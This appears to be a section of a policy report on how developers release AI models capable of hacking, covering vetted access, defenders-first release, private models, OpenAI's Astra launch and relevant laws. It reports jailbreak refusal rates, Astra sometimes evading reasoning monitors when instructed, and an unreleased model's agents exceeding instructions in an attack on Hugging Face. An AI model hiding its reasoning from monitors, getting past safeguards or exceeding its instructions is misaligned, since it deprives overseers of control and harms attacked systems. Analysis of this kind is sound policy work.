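A developer can check who is asking a question instead of guessing its purpose. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme with two levels. According to Axios, Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking safeguards, and Daybreak Red gave them a model specially trained for security research. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that Sol could still refuse some requests from Blue users.

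The protection depends on how careful the checks are. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) lists the conditions for access to Red. A company must prove its identity, accept limits on how it uses the model, and pass a review of its security practices. An individual researcher needs an invitation, an identity check, a legal declaration and a physical security key.

Blue seems to have been much easier to join. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz interviewed Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for security flaws as a hobby. Justicz said he joined by uploading only a photo of his driving licence. In two hours, GPT-5.6 Sol found him a flaw that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but someone dishonest could have joined the same way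 and kept the flaw secret.

Vetting can also expose users' confidential work to the developer. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI told individual Blue users it would train its models on their sessions from 29 November, even if they had opted out of training. Those sessions can include clients' code and unfixed flaws. After complaints, OpenAI promised a separate way to opt out. Some researchers said they would leave the programme. Some conflict over confidentiality is unavoidable because a developer has to monitor sessions to catch misuse, but it could do that without training on them.

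Vetted access has failed if someone uses an approved account, whether their own or stolen, in an attack. It can also fail less visibly, if good researchers are refused access or leave and the flaws they would have found go unnoticed.

### Access for defenders first

A defenders-first release gives early access to people who can fix problems, such as the maintainers of an operating system or the operators of a power grid, whereas vetting selects people the developer trusts. The US government took the defenders-first approach when it eased the June ban. About 100 American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before the public regained Fable 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

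The approach devotes the months before open-weight models catch up to the work that most needs a head start. It can overlook small organisations, which may lack both the money and the staff to use a solver. OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access for groups such as local governments, community banks and infrastructure operators. Organisations outside the favoured country may also have to wait, although attackers can reach them just as easily.

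A solver can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Fernholz writes that defenders can feel buried under more new work than they have the resources to handle. If attackers start using flaws that defenders learned about through early access but haven't fixed, that access hasn't protected defenders enough. Paying for more maintainers would then help more than giving defenders an even better solver.

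Someone also has to decide which defenders get access. When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the company complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, Gold reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If governments don't choose, AI companies do, and they may favour organisations that pay them.

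### No release

Keeping a solver private prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless they steal it, and the developer can always widen access later. This is the best argument for starting with narrow access. The drawback is that useful work goes undone in the meantime. For example, attackers might discover a flaw and use it to harm people when the private solver could have found it first.

A developer's staff and agents can still use a solver that is kept private, so the company alone gets whatever advantage it offers. A private solver may also cause harm, as in the July incident, where most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. Outsiders would be even less likely to notice a problem with a private model, unless it harmed them.

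### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined several of these choices when it released Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

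OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra built an attack that started from a web page in a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI gave the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later.

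The public version followed on 3 September and relies on refusals and monitoring. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five jailbreaks would get through at least once 36% of the time with Astra and 93% with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI uses separate filters and stricter limits for suspicious accounts, so these figures don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking.

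Monitoring has become less reliable in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the monitors read. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. The overview also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers and phones. OpenAI says 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Outsiders have verified little of this. Atom Heart Magazine gives OpenAI's published comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with Astra.

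| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Exploiting a specified weakness (ExploitGym) | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Finding flaws in browser engines (SEC-Bench Pro) | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Challenges solved in FrontierCyber | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 |

The restricted model is only a little more capable than Astra, and on the last test it did slightly worse. The safeguards therefore seem to be the main difference between what the public and Red customers can access. Anyone who found a reliable jailbreak for public Astra would have most of what OpenAI reserves for vetted users, and the company would need to detect it quickly.

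Fortune reports that OpenAI has also deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. Vetting users wouldn't solve that kind of problem, since a model can exceed its instructions even when its user is honest.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

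California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

The US government showed in June that it can stop a release. The Indian Express calls the ban on Fable and Mythos the first major use of American export law directly against AI models. To get the ban lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. These commitments don't bind its competitors. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing hacking risks covers some closed models but apparently no open ones.

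China may restrict open models more directly. In October, its commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November. If it takes effect and developers comply, closed models could keep their lead in hacking for longer than 6 or 7 months.

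The European and Californian laws identify the most powerful models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations in Europe and 10²⁶ in California, although the European Commission can also add models that fall below the European one. A specialised solver might need far less computing. Even if it were excellent at finding software flaws, its developer could then publish it without meeting the strictest duties in either law.
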